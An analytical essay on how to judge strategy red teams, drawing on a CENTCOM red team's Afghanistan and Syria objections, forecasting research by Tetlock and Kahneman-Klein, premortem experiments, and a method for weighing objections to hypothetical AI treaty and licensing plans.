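Occasionally a red team's objections survive long enough to be checked against later events. Alexandra Gerber, now a researcher at the RAND Corporation, served in 2012–13 on the red team at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for American military operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes the team's job as an internal audit of the command's reasoning, meant to expose faulty logic before it became part of war plans.

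Gerber writes that in 2013 the command's plans rested on two core assumptions. One was that Afghan forces could protect the government and keep the Taliban from retaking control after the NATO-led mission ended. The other was that the Syrian civil war would soon bring down President Bashar al-Assad. The red team challenged both, arguing that the Afghan forces might not be capable of the task and that Assad might stay in power longer than expected.

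The planners acknowledged that things might go this way, and then struggled to do anything about it. They had no clear process for writing a formal contingency plan unless somebody ordered one. They had no incentive to complicate work that was already complicated, and no rule required them to show the alternatives to the people making the decisions. (Many commands have since disbanded their standing red teams, and the US Army closed its red-team school in 2021.)

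Gerber proposes making planners present a red team's findings to commanders and write down their reasons for setting any aside. US intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for their own analysis since 2015. Such a record would help later readers work out what each side believed at the time. Without one, the two cases are harder to judge than they first appear.

The international mission ended in December 2014. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, after an 11-day offensive. According to the US broadcaster VOA, the 300,000-strong Afghan forces offered no significant resistance. This suggests that the red team was right, and much of what SIGAR found supports that. The highest rating that the Afghan forces achieved while the Americans were handing over responsibility for security was "independent with advisors", which meant they still relied on advisors. The Afghan air force, their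 greatest advantage over the Taliban, was not due to be self-sufficient until at least 2030.

But a planner from 2013 could reply that the assumption held until the United States withdrew the support it depended on. The Afghan forces kept the Taliban out of Kabul for more than six years after the international mission ended. In 2019, the United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes to help them, and senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that the forces were regaining territory. Then the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, cut back the airstrikes, and in May 2021 withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft at their bases.

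So the verdict depends on what the planners assumed. They were mostly right if they thought Afghan forces could hold with continued American help, but badly wrong if they thought the forces could soon manage alone. Gerber's short summary fits either assumption.

The official explanations don't settle it either. In its 2022 interim report, SIGAR called two presidents' decision to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse. The final report still begins with that decision, but describes six short-term factors that worked together and eight deeper ones that had made the forces vulnerable. The Pentagon disputed some of the conclusions. It had declined to review the interim draft, and SIGAR says it got no access to Pentagon staff.

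The argument was still going in 2026. Barndollar's *Five Years Later, Biden Was Proven Right in Withdrawing From Afghanistan* (2026) defends the withdrawal as necessary and sound. The Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) attributes the defeat less to inevitability than to American decisions that made the Taliban's return harder to stop. If that is right, the weakness that the red team saw in 2013 didn't have to end in collapse, and the team looks prescient partly because of later mistakes that it may not have foreseen.

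Congress assigned the independent Afghanistan War Commission to review the whole war. The commission had begun drafting its findings by August 2026, according to its *Interim Report 2026*. Later that month it announced a one-year extension (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026), so its final report is due in August 2027, about fourteen years after the red team raised its doubt.

The doubt about Syria did get a verdict. Assad held on until December 2024, when rebels took Damascus and he fled to Russia. Eleven years is not "soon" in any ordinary sense, so the planners were wrong to assume he would fall soon. The objection was easier to judge because it concerned a fact about Syria, which events would settle whatever Central Command did with its plans.

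Even here, it is unclear how much credit the red team deserves. Russia sent its air force to support Assad in 2015, when he was losing ground. Without that support, he might have fallen within two or three years of the red team's warning, and the planners might have claimed to be roughly right. Gerber doesn't say whether the team expected a foreign power to rescue Assad or had some other reason for its doubt.

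The wording is a bigger problem. The team argued, in Gerber's summary, that Afghan forces "might not be capable" and that Assad's rule "could prove more durable than expected". Neither claim could have been proved wrong. Had the Afghan forces won, it would still have been true in 2013 that they might not. A 70% chance that Assad would still be in power at the end of 2015 would have been something that others could check. (There are good reasons to hedge in a headquarters where people already resent the red team, but hedging makes the advice very hard to mark afterwards.)

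The two cases also come from a former member's recollection, more than twelve years later, in an article that argues for more red-teaming. Gerber offers them as key examples and doesn't list the team's other objections, so we can't tell whether the team made two good calls out of three, which would be impressive, or two out of forty.

### How many verdicts it takes

If these difficulties disappeared and every settled objection were clearly marked right or wrong, how many settled objections would it take to tell a good critic from someone who is guessing?

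Say that the good critic is right 70% of the time and the guesser 50%. The examiner wants a test that a guesser passes at most 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and that the good critic passes 80% of the time (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of settled objections is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5,

which rounds up to 37. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice the examiner would pass anyone who got at least 24 of the 37 right.

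A model red-teamer writes down whether each attack will work, then runs it and checks. If each attack takes five minutes, the red-teamer can collect 37 results in 185 minutes. A strategy critic who gets one settled objection every five years needs 185 years to collect as many. If events settle only five in every hundred objections, the critic also has to make about 740 objections.

If the attacks are all rewordings of one another, the afternoon's 37 results are weaker evidence than 37 independent results would be, because the attacks will tend to succeed or fail together. Likewise, a critic who makes ten objections to a treaty may claim ten correct predictions if it collapses, but all ten share a single outcome.

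A coin flip is also too lenient a benchmark for the critic. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts answers ten arguments that effective strategy is impossible, but still concludes that the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully are weak at best. If 70% of plans fail, a critic who always predicts failure will be right 70% of the time without any insight.

Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar point with weather forecasters. Someone who forecasts whether it will rain in the Atacama Desert, where it almost never does, will nearly always score better than someone who does the same on Mount Washington, where the weather is hard to predict. They propose comparing each person with colleagues who judged the same questions using similar information. By this standard, which they call relative foresight, a critic gets credit for being right only when others were less accurate.

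This is a fairer test, but it can take even more data. Suppose the 70% critic has a colleague who is right 50% of the time on the same questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. In half of the cases, both are right or both are wrong, which doesn't help to rank them. The examiner therefore needs about 74 settled objections to get 37 that separate the two. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that one or a few cases can't distinguish skill from luck, and say that the better judges should become apparent in the long run. At one verdict every five years, 74 verdicts would take 370 years.

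Large differences in skill show up sooner. By the same formula, distinguishing a critic who is right 90% of the time from a coin flip takes eight settled objections, compared with 153 for a critic who is right 60% of the time. Even eight would take forty years to accumulate, about the length of a career.

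## What happens to critics' judgement without feedback

While critics wait for events to show whether their objections were right, they notice which ones change people's minds and which ones people ignore, and they learn from that. Psychologists have studied how this kind of experience affects judgement, mostly in other professions. It can produce real skill, but it can also make people confident and wrong.

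### The typhoid physician

In the early 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever early. He believed the tongue showed it first, so he felt his patients' tongues and predicted who would fall ill. He was always right. But he didn't wash his hands, so he carried the disease from one patient to the next, and each new case made his method look better.

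Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell this story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They call the physician's situation a *wicked* learning environment, one in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it links each outcome to the judgement it bears on. They argue that people need a kind environment to develop accurate intuitions, and that intuitions formed in a wicked one are likely to be mistaken.

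They divide any inference into a learning setting, where a person picks up a pattern, and a target setting, where the person uses it to predict or choose. Their running example is a personnel manager who learns from past employees how well a test predicts performance, then uses the test on new applicants. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only by random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, which can happen in several ways. The hiring examples below are theirs, and the red-teaming examples apply the same scheme to critics.

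| What is wrong with the learning setting | Hiring | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing | Nobody hired the low scorers, so the manager never sees how they would have done | Owners drop the plans with the worst flaws, so the critic never sees those plans fail |
| It includes cases that no longer arise | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | A tester relies on experience with attacks that developers have since blocked |
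| People's own actions have changed it | New employees get excellent mentors, which improves their performance | A critic warns that a rival will cheat, the planners start cheating first, and the rival follows |
| It has nothing in common with the target | The manager judges applicants by their looks | A critic learns which objections win applause, and applause is unrelated to which plans fail |

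Random error can also do a lot of damage. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a kind environment with a lot of noise may leave people with worse predictions than some wicked ones. More experience helps against noise, but it may not help at all against a systematic mismatch, so the physician could have examined another thousand tongues without finding his mistake.

People also tend to assume that the two settings match, partly because it's hard to know what else to do. Someone who realises that cases are missing still has to guess what they would have shown.

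The table's last row probably describes the biggest danger for a strategy critic, because the critic quickly learns only whether an objection persuaded anyone. In the earlier example, half of a critic's 100 objections were sound, and the owners dropped or repaired 80 of the plans. A critic who counts every changed plan as proof of a sound objection will claim to be right 80% of the time, years before the outcomes of the other 20 plans suggest a figure of 25%.

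An audience that knows the subject will reject many bad objections, so persuasiveness is some evidence that an objection is right. But that audience may also reward objections for being new, frightening or hard to answer on the spot, and a critic who practises in front of it can get better at raising such objections without getting better at finding flaws.

People who red-team models can also end up in a wicked environment. If a faulty program scores their attacks and they don't read the model's answers themselves, they learn to write attacks that the program wrongly counts as successes.

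### Two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions failed, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions often worked. They expected to disagree about expertise when they began a joint project, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions necessary for developing skilled intuition.

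The first condition is an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what happens next. The second is an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by going through specific cases with them. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition because share prices already reflect any public information that could predict them. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding fail the second because they have had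 no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

Model red-teaming does well on both conditions, although the skill may not last, because developers change the models.

Strategy red-teaming clearly fails the second condition, because verdicts are rare. The first is harder to assess. Kahneman and Klein place long-term political forecasts in a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They ask the reader to imagine the 20th century if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But they count warfare, like poker, as both uncertain and highly valid, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of winning.

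The reliability of a critic's judgement probably depends on the objection. Someone who warns that a large construction programme will run late can draw on many earlier programmes, but someone who warns about how two governments will behave ten years into a treaty on superintelligence has much less to draw on.

This is a case of what Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*, in which professionals have skill at some of their tasks and little at others. Auditors can be expert on hard data such as unpaid invoices and much weaker on signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. An engineer who can fool a data centre's monitoring device may have no special insight into whether a government would want to fool it. Kahneman and Klein say that both the professionals and the people watching them struggle to see where the skill stops.

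Confidence doesn't mark the boundary. It often depends on how well the pieces of a story fit together rather than on how good the evidence is, so flimsy evidence that keeps pointing the same way can make people very sure. A detailed account of how a treaty would collapse, with every step leading to the next, has just this quality. (So does a detailed account of how it would succeed.)

Even good feedback may not reduce a person's confidence. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt he could tell how each new candidate would do. He named this the "illusion of validity". For a red team, this suggests that people need to use verdicts to adjust how much weight they give a critic's advice, since the verdicts may not change how sure the critic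 feels.

Writing down its reasons helps a strategy red team, because a reader can find a contradiction or a false premise without waiting to see how the strategy turns out. But the team usually still has to rely on intuition to decide how likely each step in an argument is and which objections to put first, because it has no formula for either.

A simple statistical rule would help a critic that had one. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared such rules with clinicians' judgements. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules' main advantage was consistency. But building such a rule requires a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome. A critic can find both for late construction projects, but not for treaties to delay superintelligence.

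### Political experts, scored 25 years later

Kahneman and Klein relied on *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, for the claim that long-term political forecasting is hopeless. It is the best-known study of experts who work with little feedback, and people often overstate its findings. For example, the Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, summarised it as showing that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp".

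Tetlock has since corrected this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The paper says his book found that experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader and economic indicators. But the book didn't find that experts were no better than chance. It covered forecasts of one to five years, so it had no data on whether anyone could see further ahead, and Kahneman and Klein went beyond the evidence when they called the task "simply impossible".

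The 2024 paper does have such data, from side exercises in the same project. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people about 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. They estimated how likely each was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and back this up with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the 13 had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, including 11 nuclear experts. He also asked this second group, which included nine experts on borders, 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. They spent about a minute on each country. The last of the 25-year periods ended in 2022, and the researchers could then score all the forecasts.

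The researchers mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, one who gives 90% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers also scored a rule that always predicts no change and a rule that gives every case the overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

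| | Experts | Non-experts | "No change" rule | True-frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

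Nuclear experts did better than non-experts even at 25 years. Border experts had no advantage over non-experts at any range, though both groups beat the simple rules.

We can also use the paper's counts for a calculation closer to what a red team does. If we count any forecast above 50% as a warning and leave out forecasts of exactly 50%, we can measure the precision and recall of a critic's warnings, just as we can for a judge's verdicts on a model.

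| | Warnings that came true | Changes that drew a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 51 of 66 (77%) | 51 of 69 (74%) |
| Non-experts on nuclear weapons | 46 of 83 (55%) | 46 of 111 (41%) |
| Border experts | 56 of 74 (76%) | 56 of 152 (37%) |
| Non-experts on borders | 110 of 151 (73%) | 110 of 324 (34%) |

(These are counts of forecasts, so one country's test can appear many times, once for each person and period.)

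Tetlock and colleagues had expected experts to raise too many alarms, because alarms make their field look important. But the nuclear experts raised fewer false alarms than the non-experts did. On border changes, the more common failure was giving no warning, and even experts missed almost two-thirds of the changes. A strategy red team that worries only about false alarms could easily miss real problems too.

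The nuclear result depends on very few events. Of the countries on the lists, only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. India tested weapons in 1998, Pakistan followed later that year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The experts' successful warnings therefore come from roughly two episodes, however many forecasts the researchers counted. The researchers acknowledge that they chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, that the samples were small, and that the scale forced anyone who thought a risk was 3% to say either 0 or 10%.

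They also checked how much the scores depend on luck. If Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the experts' advantage would have grown slightly. Nuclear war would have made a much bigger difference. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. We can't tell from one run of history whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

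Few other studies cover forecasts this far ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that reliable statistics for checking them may no longer exist.

Still, the nuclear experts must have known something. One of the 1997 forecasters reasoned that strong forces deterred many states that could build a bomb, and that South Asia and North Korea were the places where sanctions would fail. The pattern of forecasts suggests that most of the experts reasoned similarly. The causes behind this reasoning stayed in place for 25 years. The same kind of knowledge would help a critic of an AI treaty if the treaty's fate depends on causes that last as long, such as which countries can make advanced chips. It would help much less if the outcome depends on a change of leader.

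### What the premortem experiments measured

If long experience doesn't reliably train strategy critics, a good procedure might make up for it. The best-known one is the premortem, which *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) introduced to business readers. The leader briefs a team on a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. The team members spend a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then take turns reading them out until the list is complete. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

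Klein supported the premortem with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This widely known claim misstates the result. Collins explains in *The premortem* that people came up with about 30% *more* reasons. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

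Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons, four of them real threats to the plan. With a premortem it lists 13. If the extra three are as good as the rest, the team has found about one more real threat. If all three are worthless, the share of real threats has fallen from 40% to 31%, and the plan's owner has more to read. A count of reasons can't distinguish these cases. (Two years later, in the paper with Kahneman, Klein described the finding correctly, as people generating more criticisms.)

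Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

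Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Suppose a premortem lowers a team's confidence in its plan from 80% to 60%. If the plan's true chance of success is 50%, the team's expected Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.26. If the true chance is 90%, the score worsens from 0.10 to 0.18. People tend to be overconfident about their plans, so the first case may well be more common. But nobody carried out the students' lockdown, so we can't tell from the experiment which case it was.

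Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, repeated the confidence result with 53 students, using a plan for dealing with a security breach at a university. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group, though a sample that small could miss a sizeable difference. The poster lists better idea generation among the implications, which is much the same mistake as the one about the 30%, because the students rated only their confidence in the plan and their understanding of it. The researchers left the quality of reasons and solutions to future studies.

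*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest recent test, is less encouraging. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined failing and listed reasons, while others imagined succeeding, imagined an unspecified outcome, or did nothing. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and didn't affect whether they took steps to improve their results.

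Luck does decide many basketball games, so blaming it isn't always a mistake. These people also worked alone, which leaves out a large part of what Klein thought the premortem was for. In one of his examples, a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops that soldiers carried. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Raising that problem took no foresight, and the team could check it. A premortem may be most useful for getting people to say what they already know, which would work even if they judged the future poorly.

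One experiment did check the reasons against real events. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming, and Collins describes the experiment. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, each had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real case in which the people responsible had missed some serious risks. A panel of senior academics scored the teams' lists without knowing which method each team had used, and noted which teams had found the risks from the real case. The premortem teams found them more often. They also produced more risks that the panel rated highly, and better changes to the plan.

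This is the strongest evidence for the premortem, because the risks could be partly checked against what actually happened, but it comes from only about 20 teams and a single case. The panel's ratings are less convincing than the match with history, since a risk had to be both plausible and *creative* to count as high quality. An obvious risk could miss that standard and still cause the project to fail. In a contest between critics, the same rule would encourage clever objections over more important but dull ones.

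A team can find a flaw in its plan and still not fix it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were starting a year-long video game project. On average they listed 17.8 reasons why the project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of their main worries was that the games were too complicated, but surprisingly few teams then simplified them.

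With projects of this length, a researcher could run a better experiment by keeping each team's list, waiting a year and checking which of the predicted problems had occurred. Organisations that use premortems routinely could do the same with their old files. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, recommends premortems after reviewing 39 of them from almost eight years of use at the Savannah River nuclear site. By the time of that review, many of the projects had presumably already run into any problems they were going to have.

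### Whether good judgement carries over

Defenders of strategy red-teaming could reasonably reply that good judgement may be partly a general skill, which people can learn where feedback is quick and then use where it is slow. For example, a critic might spend a year forecasting elections and exchange rates, check how often the events they gave a 70% chance happened, and then red-team a treaty.

There is good evidence for the first half of this. After his 2005 book, Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reviews the results. The best forecasters were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the other participants, who were themselves well above average. They were also more open-minded and spent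 more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in a collaborative team were also associated with better results, and an organisation can provide both.

There is less evidence on the second half. The 25-year study offers a clue, because the researchers split the Brier score into parts. One part, *calibration*, measures whether things happen as often as the forecaster says they will. Another measures how well the forecaster separates cases that will happen from cases that won't.

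Calibration hardly varied. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the error was 0.002 for nuclear experts and 0.003 for non-experts, and on borders it was 0.002 for both. The nuclear experts' advantage came almost entirely from telling the cases apart, where they scored 0.046 against the non-experts' 0.023 (higher is better). The border experts scored 0.033, slightly below the non-experts' 0.038. The groups were small, and about 65% of all forecasts were zero, which makes good calibration easier. But the pattern fits the idea that calibration is a fairly general skill, while telling the cases apart takes knowledge of the subject, so experts do it better only in subjects where such knowledge exists.

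Strategy red-teaming needs critics who can tell which objections will prove right more than it needs critics who are well calibrated. Suppose a critic raises 100 objections and gives each a 12% chance of proving right. If 12 do, the critic is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped the plan's owner work out which 12 to worry about.

General skill can still prevent some errors. Suppose a critic thinks that the treaty has a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year. If the risk is constant and each year is independent, the chance of a breakdown within 14 years is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. If the critic still puts the 14-year risk at 2%, a colleague can catch the mistake with a calculator, without waiting to see whether the treaty breaks down. Tetlock's forecasters made a milder version of this mistake. They raised their estimates for longer periods, but those who had given a five-year risk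 of 10% or more mostly raised them too little.

The average of enough people's forecasts was also more accurate than the typical individual's in both subjects and over every period, with the largest gain at 25 years. A red team can average its members' probabilities with almost no effort. This reduces random errors but not errors that the members share.

A record on short-range questions might also show whose long-range judgement to trust. Expertise gave no advantage on questions about borders, even at five years, and error on those questions grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. If that pattern held generally, a client could test critics on five-year questions about chip exports before asking them about 2040. But the comparison involves only two subjects, and people with good records can still disagree about the long run. *Subjective-probability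 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and proven forecasters went on disagreeing through four months of discussion.

Hogarth and colleagues suggest changing the environment instead of waiting for skills to transfer. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched a simulation produce a series of outcomes, then answered probability questions that most people get wrong. Their answers were quite accurate, and they were confident in them. Strategy critics could get similar practice from documents with planted flaws or from simulated crises, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend for forecasters. But the designer of a simulated treaty has to decide how the rival government behaves, so critics who practise on it will learn a good deal about the designer's beliefs, which may be wrong.

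## How to tell a cheap objection from a decisive one

Even a skilled critic will raise more objections to a plan than anyone can act on, and few of them will be confirmed or refuted in time to help. But the plan's owner can often work out now what would follow if an objection were true. An objection is *decisive* if its truth would change which of the available plans is best. It is *cheap* if it takes little effort to make and would leave the choice unchanged even if true.

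### What an objection is worth

Suppose a government is choosing between two plans for slowing the development of superintelligence. Plan X is a treaty with a rival power that caps the computing power of AI companies and sends inspectors to check. Plan Y is a national licensing law, under which a regulator must approve each powerful model before a company trains it. Officials give the treaty a 40% chance of success and the law 35%, so they prefer the treaty. (All the figures for these two plans are invented.)

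A critic then points out that the rival could hide a data centre from the inspectors. If the critic is right, the treaty's chance is only 30%. The law never relied on inspecting the rival, so its chance stays at 35%. The officials should switch to the law, which gains them 5 percentage points.

In general,

worth of an objection = value of the plan chosen after hearing it − value of the plan chosen before,

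with both values calculated from the revised beliefs. The revised beliefs matter because it's tempting to compare the law's 35% with the treaty's original 40% and conclude that the objection cost the government five points. If the critic is right, though, the treaty never had a 40% chance. The officials only thought it did.

Another critic warns that new leaders tend to lose interest in their predecessors' AI policies, and the officials decide that this takes ten points off both plans, leaving the treaty at 30% and the law at 25%. The officials should still choose the treaty, so the objection, though true, makes no difference to this choice.

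We can write the two cases as one formula. If an objection takes *d* points from the leading plan and *e* points from the runner-up, and the leader was *g* points ahead, then

worth = max(0, *d* − *e* − *g*).

The hidden data centre objection is worth 10 − 0 − 5 = 5. The fickle leaders objection comes to 10 − 10 − 5 = −5, so it is worth zero. An objection that took four points from the treaty alone would also be worth zero, because the treaty would still be ahead.

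The formula doesn't include the effort behind an objection. A year of research might show that the treaty is three points worse than everybody thought without changing the decision, while one sentence from a junior official might reverse it.

Whether an objection is decisive depends on the other options. If the only alternative to the treaty were to do nothing, with a 10% chance of success, pointing out the hidden data centre would not change the decision, because a treaty with a 30% chance would still be far better. So the same objection can be decisive for one government and irrelevant for another that has fewer choices.

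An objection that applies to every existing plan may still help someone invent a new one. Worried about fickle leaders, the officials might design a licensing body with its own guaranteed funding, which would keep working when governments change. If this third plan has a 38% chance, the objection that was worth nothing is now worth 38 − 30 = 8 points.

Small objections can add up too. Two unrelated objections that each take three points from the treaty don't change the decision separately, but together they bring the treaty down to 34%, one point below the law. An owner who discards each objection because it wouldn't change the decision alone can end up with the wrong plan without making an obvious mistake, so it's safer to keep a running total of the points lost.

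In practice, owners rarely have such exact figures. But some features of an objection suggest whether *d* − *e* is likely to be large, and an owner can look for them without waiting to see what happens.

### Objections that fit every plan

The objection "The future is unpredictable, so this will probably go wrong" applies to the treaty, to the law and to doing nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, calls an argument that people can use against anything a "fully general counterargument" (*Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, 2007). He describes an acquaintance who had learned that experts are overconfident and used this to dismiss them, then offered a complicated and error-prone extrapolation of his own, to which the same warning applied.

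Knowing more doesn't protect people from this. Yudkowsky cites the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people put more effort into attacking arguments they disagree with than arguments they like. Politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this bias because they had more counterarguments to draw on. A well-read critic can therefore find a general objection to any plan they dislike, and may not notice that it applies equally to the plan they prefer.

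The remedy is to ask the critic to name a plan that the objection does not count against. The objection about a hidden data centre passes this test, since the critic can name the licensing law. The objection that the future is unpredictable fails, as does any objection that cuts every plan's chances by the same proportion. If half of all government programmes collapse for unforeseen reasons, the treaty's chances fall to 20% and the law's to 17.5%, so the treaty is still ahead.

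The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, similarly distinguishes "paradigmatic" criticism, which challenges a field's whole way of thinking, from specific criticism. Psychiatrists, he writes, will cheerfully agree that their profession is systemically racist, a charge that doesn't imply any particular psychiatrist is doing anything wrong. They get defensive when someone asks why they prescribe esketamine, a newer product, instead of ordinary ketamine for depression that hasn't responded to other treatment, a question that suggests they should learn to use a different drug.

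His main subject is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. One critic had told its members that they treat people as individuals when people are really interdependent. Another had reviewed the criminal justice programme at Open Philanthropy and argued that it did much less good than the organisation's other programmes and that this had been easy to see for some time. Alexander noticed three differences. He could have predicted the conclusion of the first criticism before reading it, but not that of the second. He could name people who would lose status if the second was right. And the second had an obvious implication, which was to cancel the programme. (Open Philanthropy did eventually stop it.)

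The criminal justice review does well on the value formula because it claimed that one use of the money was worse than another, which is the difference *d* − *e*. The point about interdependence might be true of every grant the movement has made, in which case it gives no reason to move money from one to another.

Predictability is also a good warning sign. Suppose a critic's usual objection to treaties is that the rival will cheat, and the critic raises it for 95% of the treaties that have this flaw and 90% of those that don't. An official who thinks a new treaty is 50% likely to have the flaw should raise that estimate only to about 51% when the critic objects. If the critic raised the objection for 60% of the flawed treaties and only 10% of the others, the official should raise the estimate to about 86%. These estimates reflect only the fact that the critic objected. The official has to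 weigh any evidence the critic supplies separately, however predictable the critic is.

Whether an objection upsets anyone seems to be a weaker test. Alexander lists several questions that could start a fight between psychiatrists, including whether it's ethical to charge poor patients large fees for missed appointments. But people also get angry about false accusations. Anger shows that an objection has consequences for someone in particular, which rules out the vaguest objections, but those consequences may have little to do with which plan is best.

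When Alexander wrote his essay, he expected somebody to argue the opposite, that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off the paradigmatic kind. In a follow-up carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he notes that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later published something like that. Both could be right about the organisations they have in mind. An organisation can welcome both sweeping criticism that requires nothing of it and detailed criticism that requires only small changes. It has most reason to resist an objection that would make it abandon its plan, whether sweeping or specific.

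Alexander doesn't think sweeping criticism is always useless, but he advises people who want a new paradigm to collect specific failures first. The complaint that mattered most against Newton's theory of gravity was that its prediction for Mercury's orbit was off by only about forty arc-seconds per century. He suggests that a hundred complaints like the criminal justice review might reveal a broader failure. This is the running total again, with the added hope that the failures share a cause.

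### Assumptions that carry weight

An objection can apply to one plan only and still be trivial. The US Army faced a version of this problem in the late 1980s, when it was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. The Soviet empire then collapsed, and nobody could say which trends would last. RAND, a policy research organisation, developed an alternative, which *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out in five steps.

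1. Planners list the important assumptions behind a plan. An assumption is *important* if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan.
2. They work out which of these assumptions are *vulnerable*, meaning that some plausible event could make them false within the period that the plan covers. The planners don't have to predict that the event will happen.
3. They choose signposts to warn them if one of these assumptions starts to fail.
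4. They define *shaping actions*, which are meant to keep an assumption from failing (or to make it fail, if that would be welcome).
5. They define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar describes the assumptions that remain after the first two steps as "load-bearing" and vulnerable. An objection is unlikely to be decisive unless it challenges one of these assumptions.

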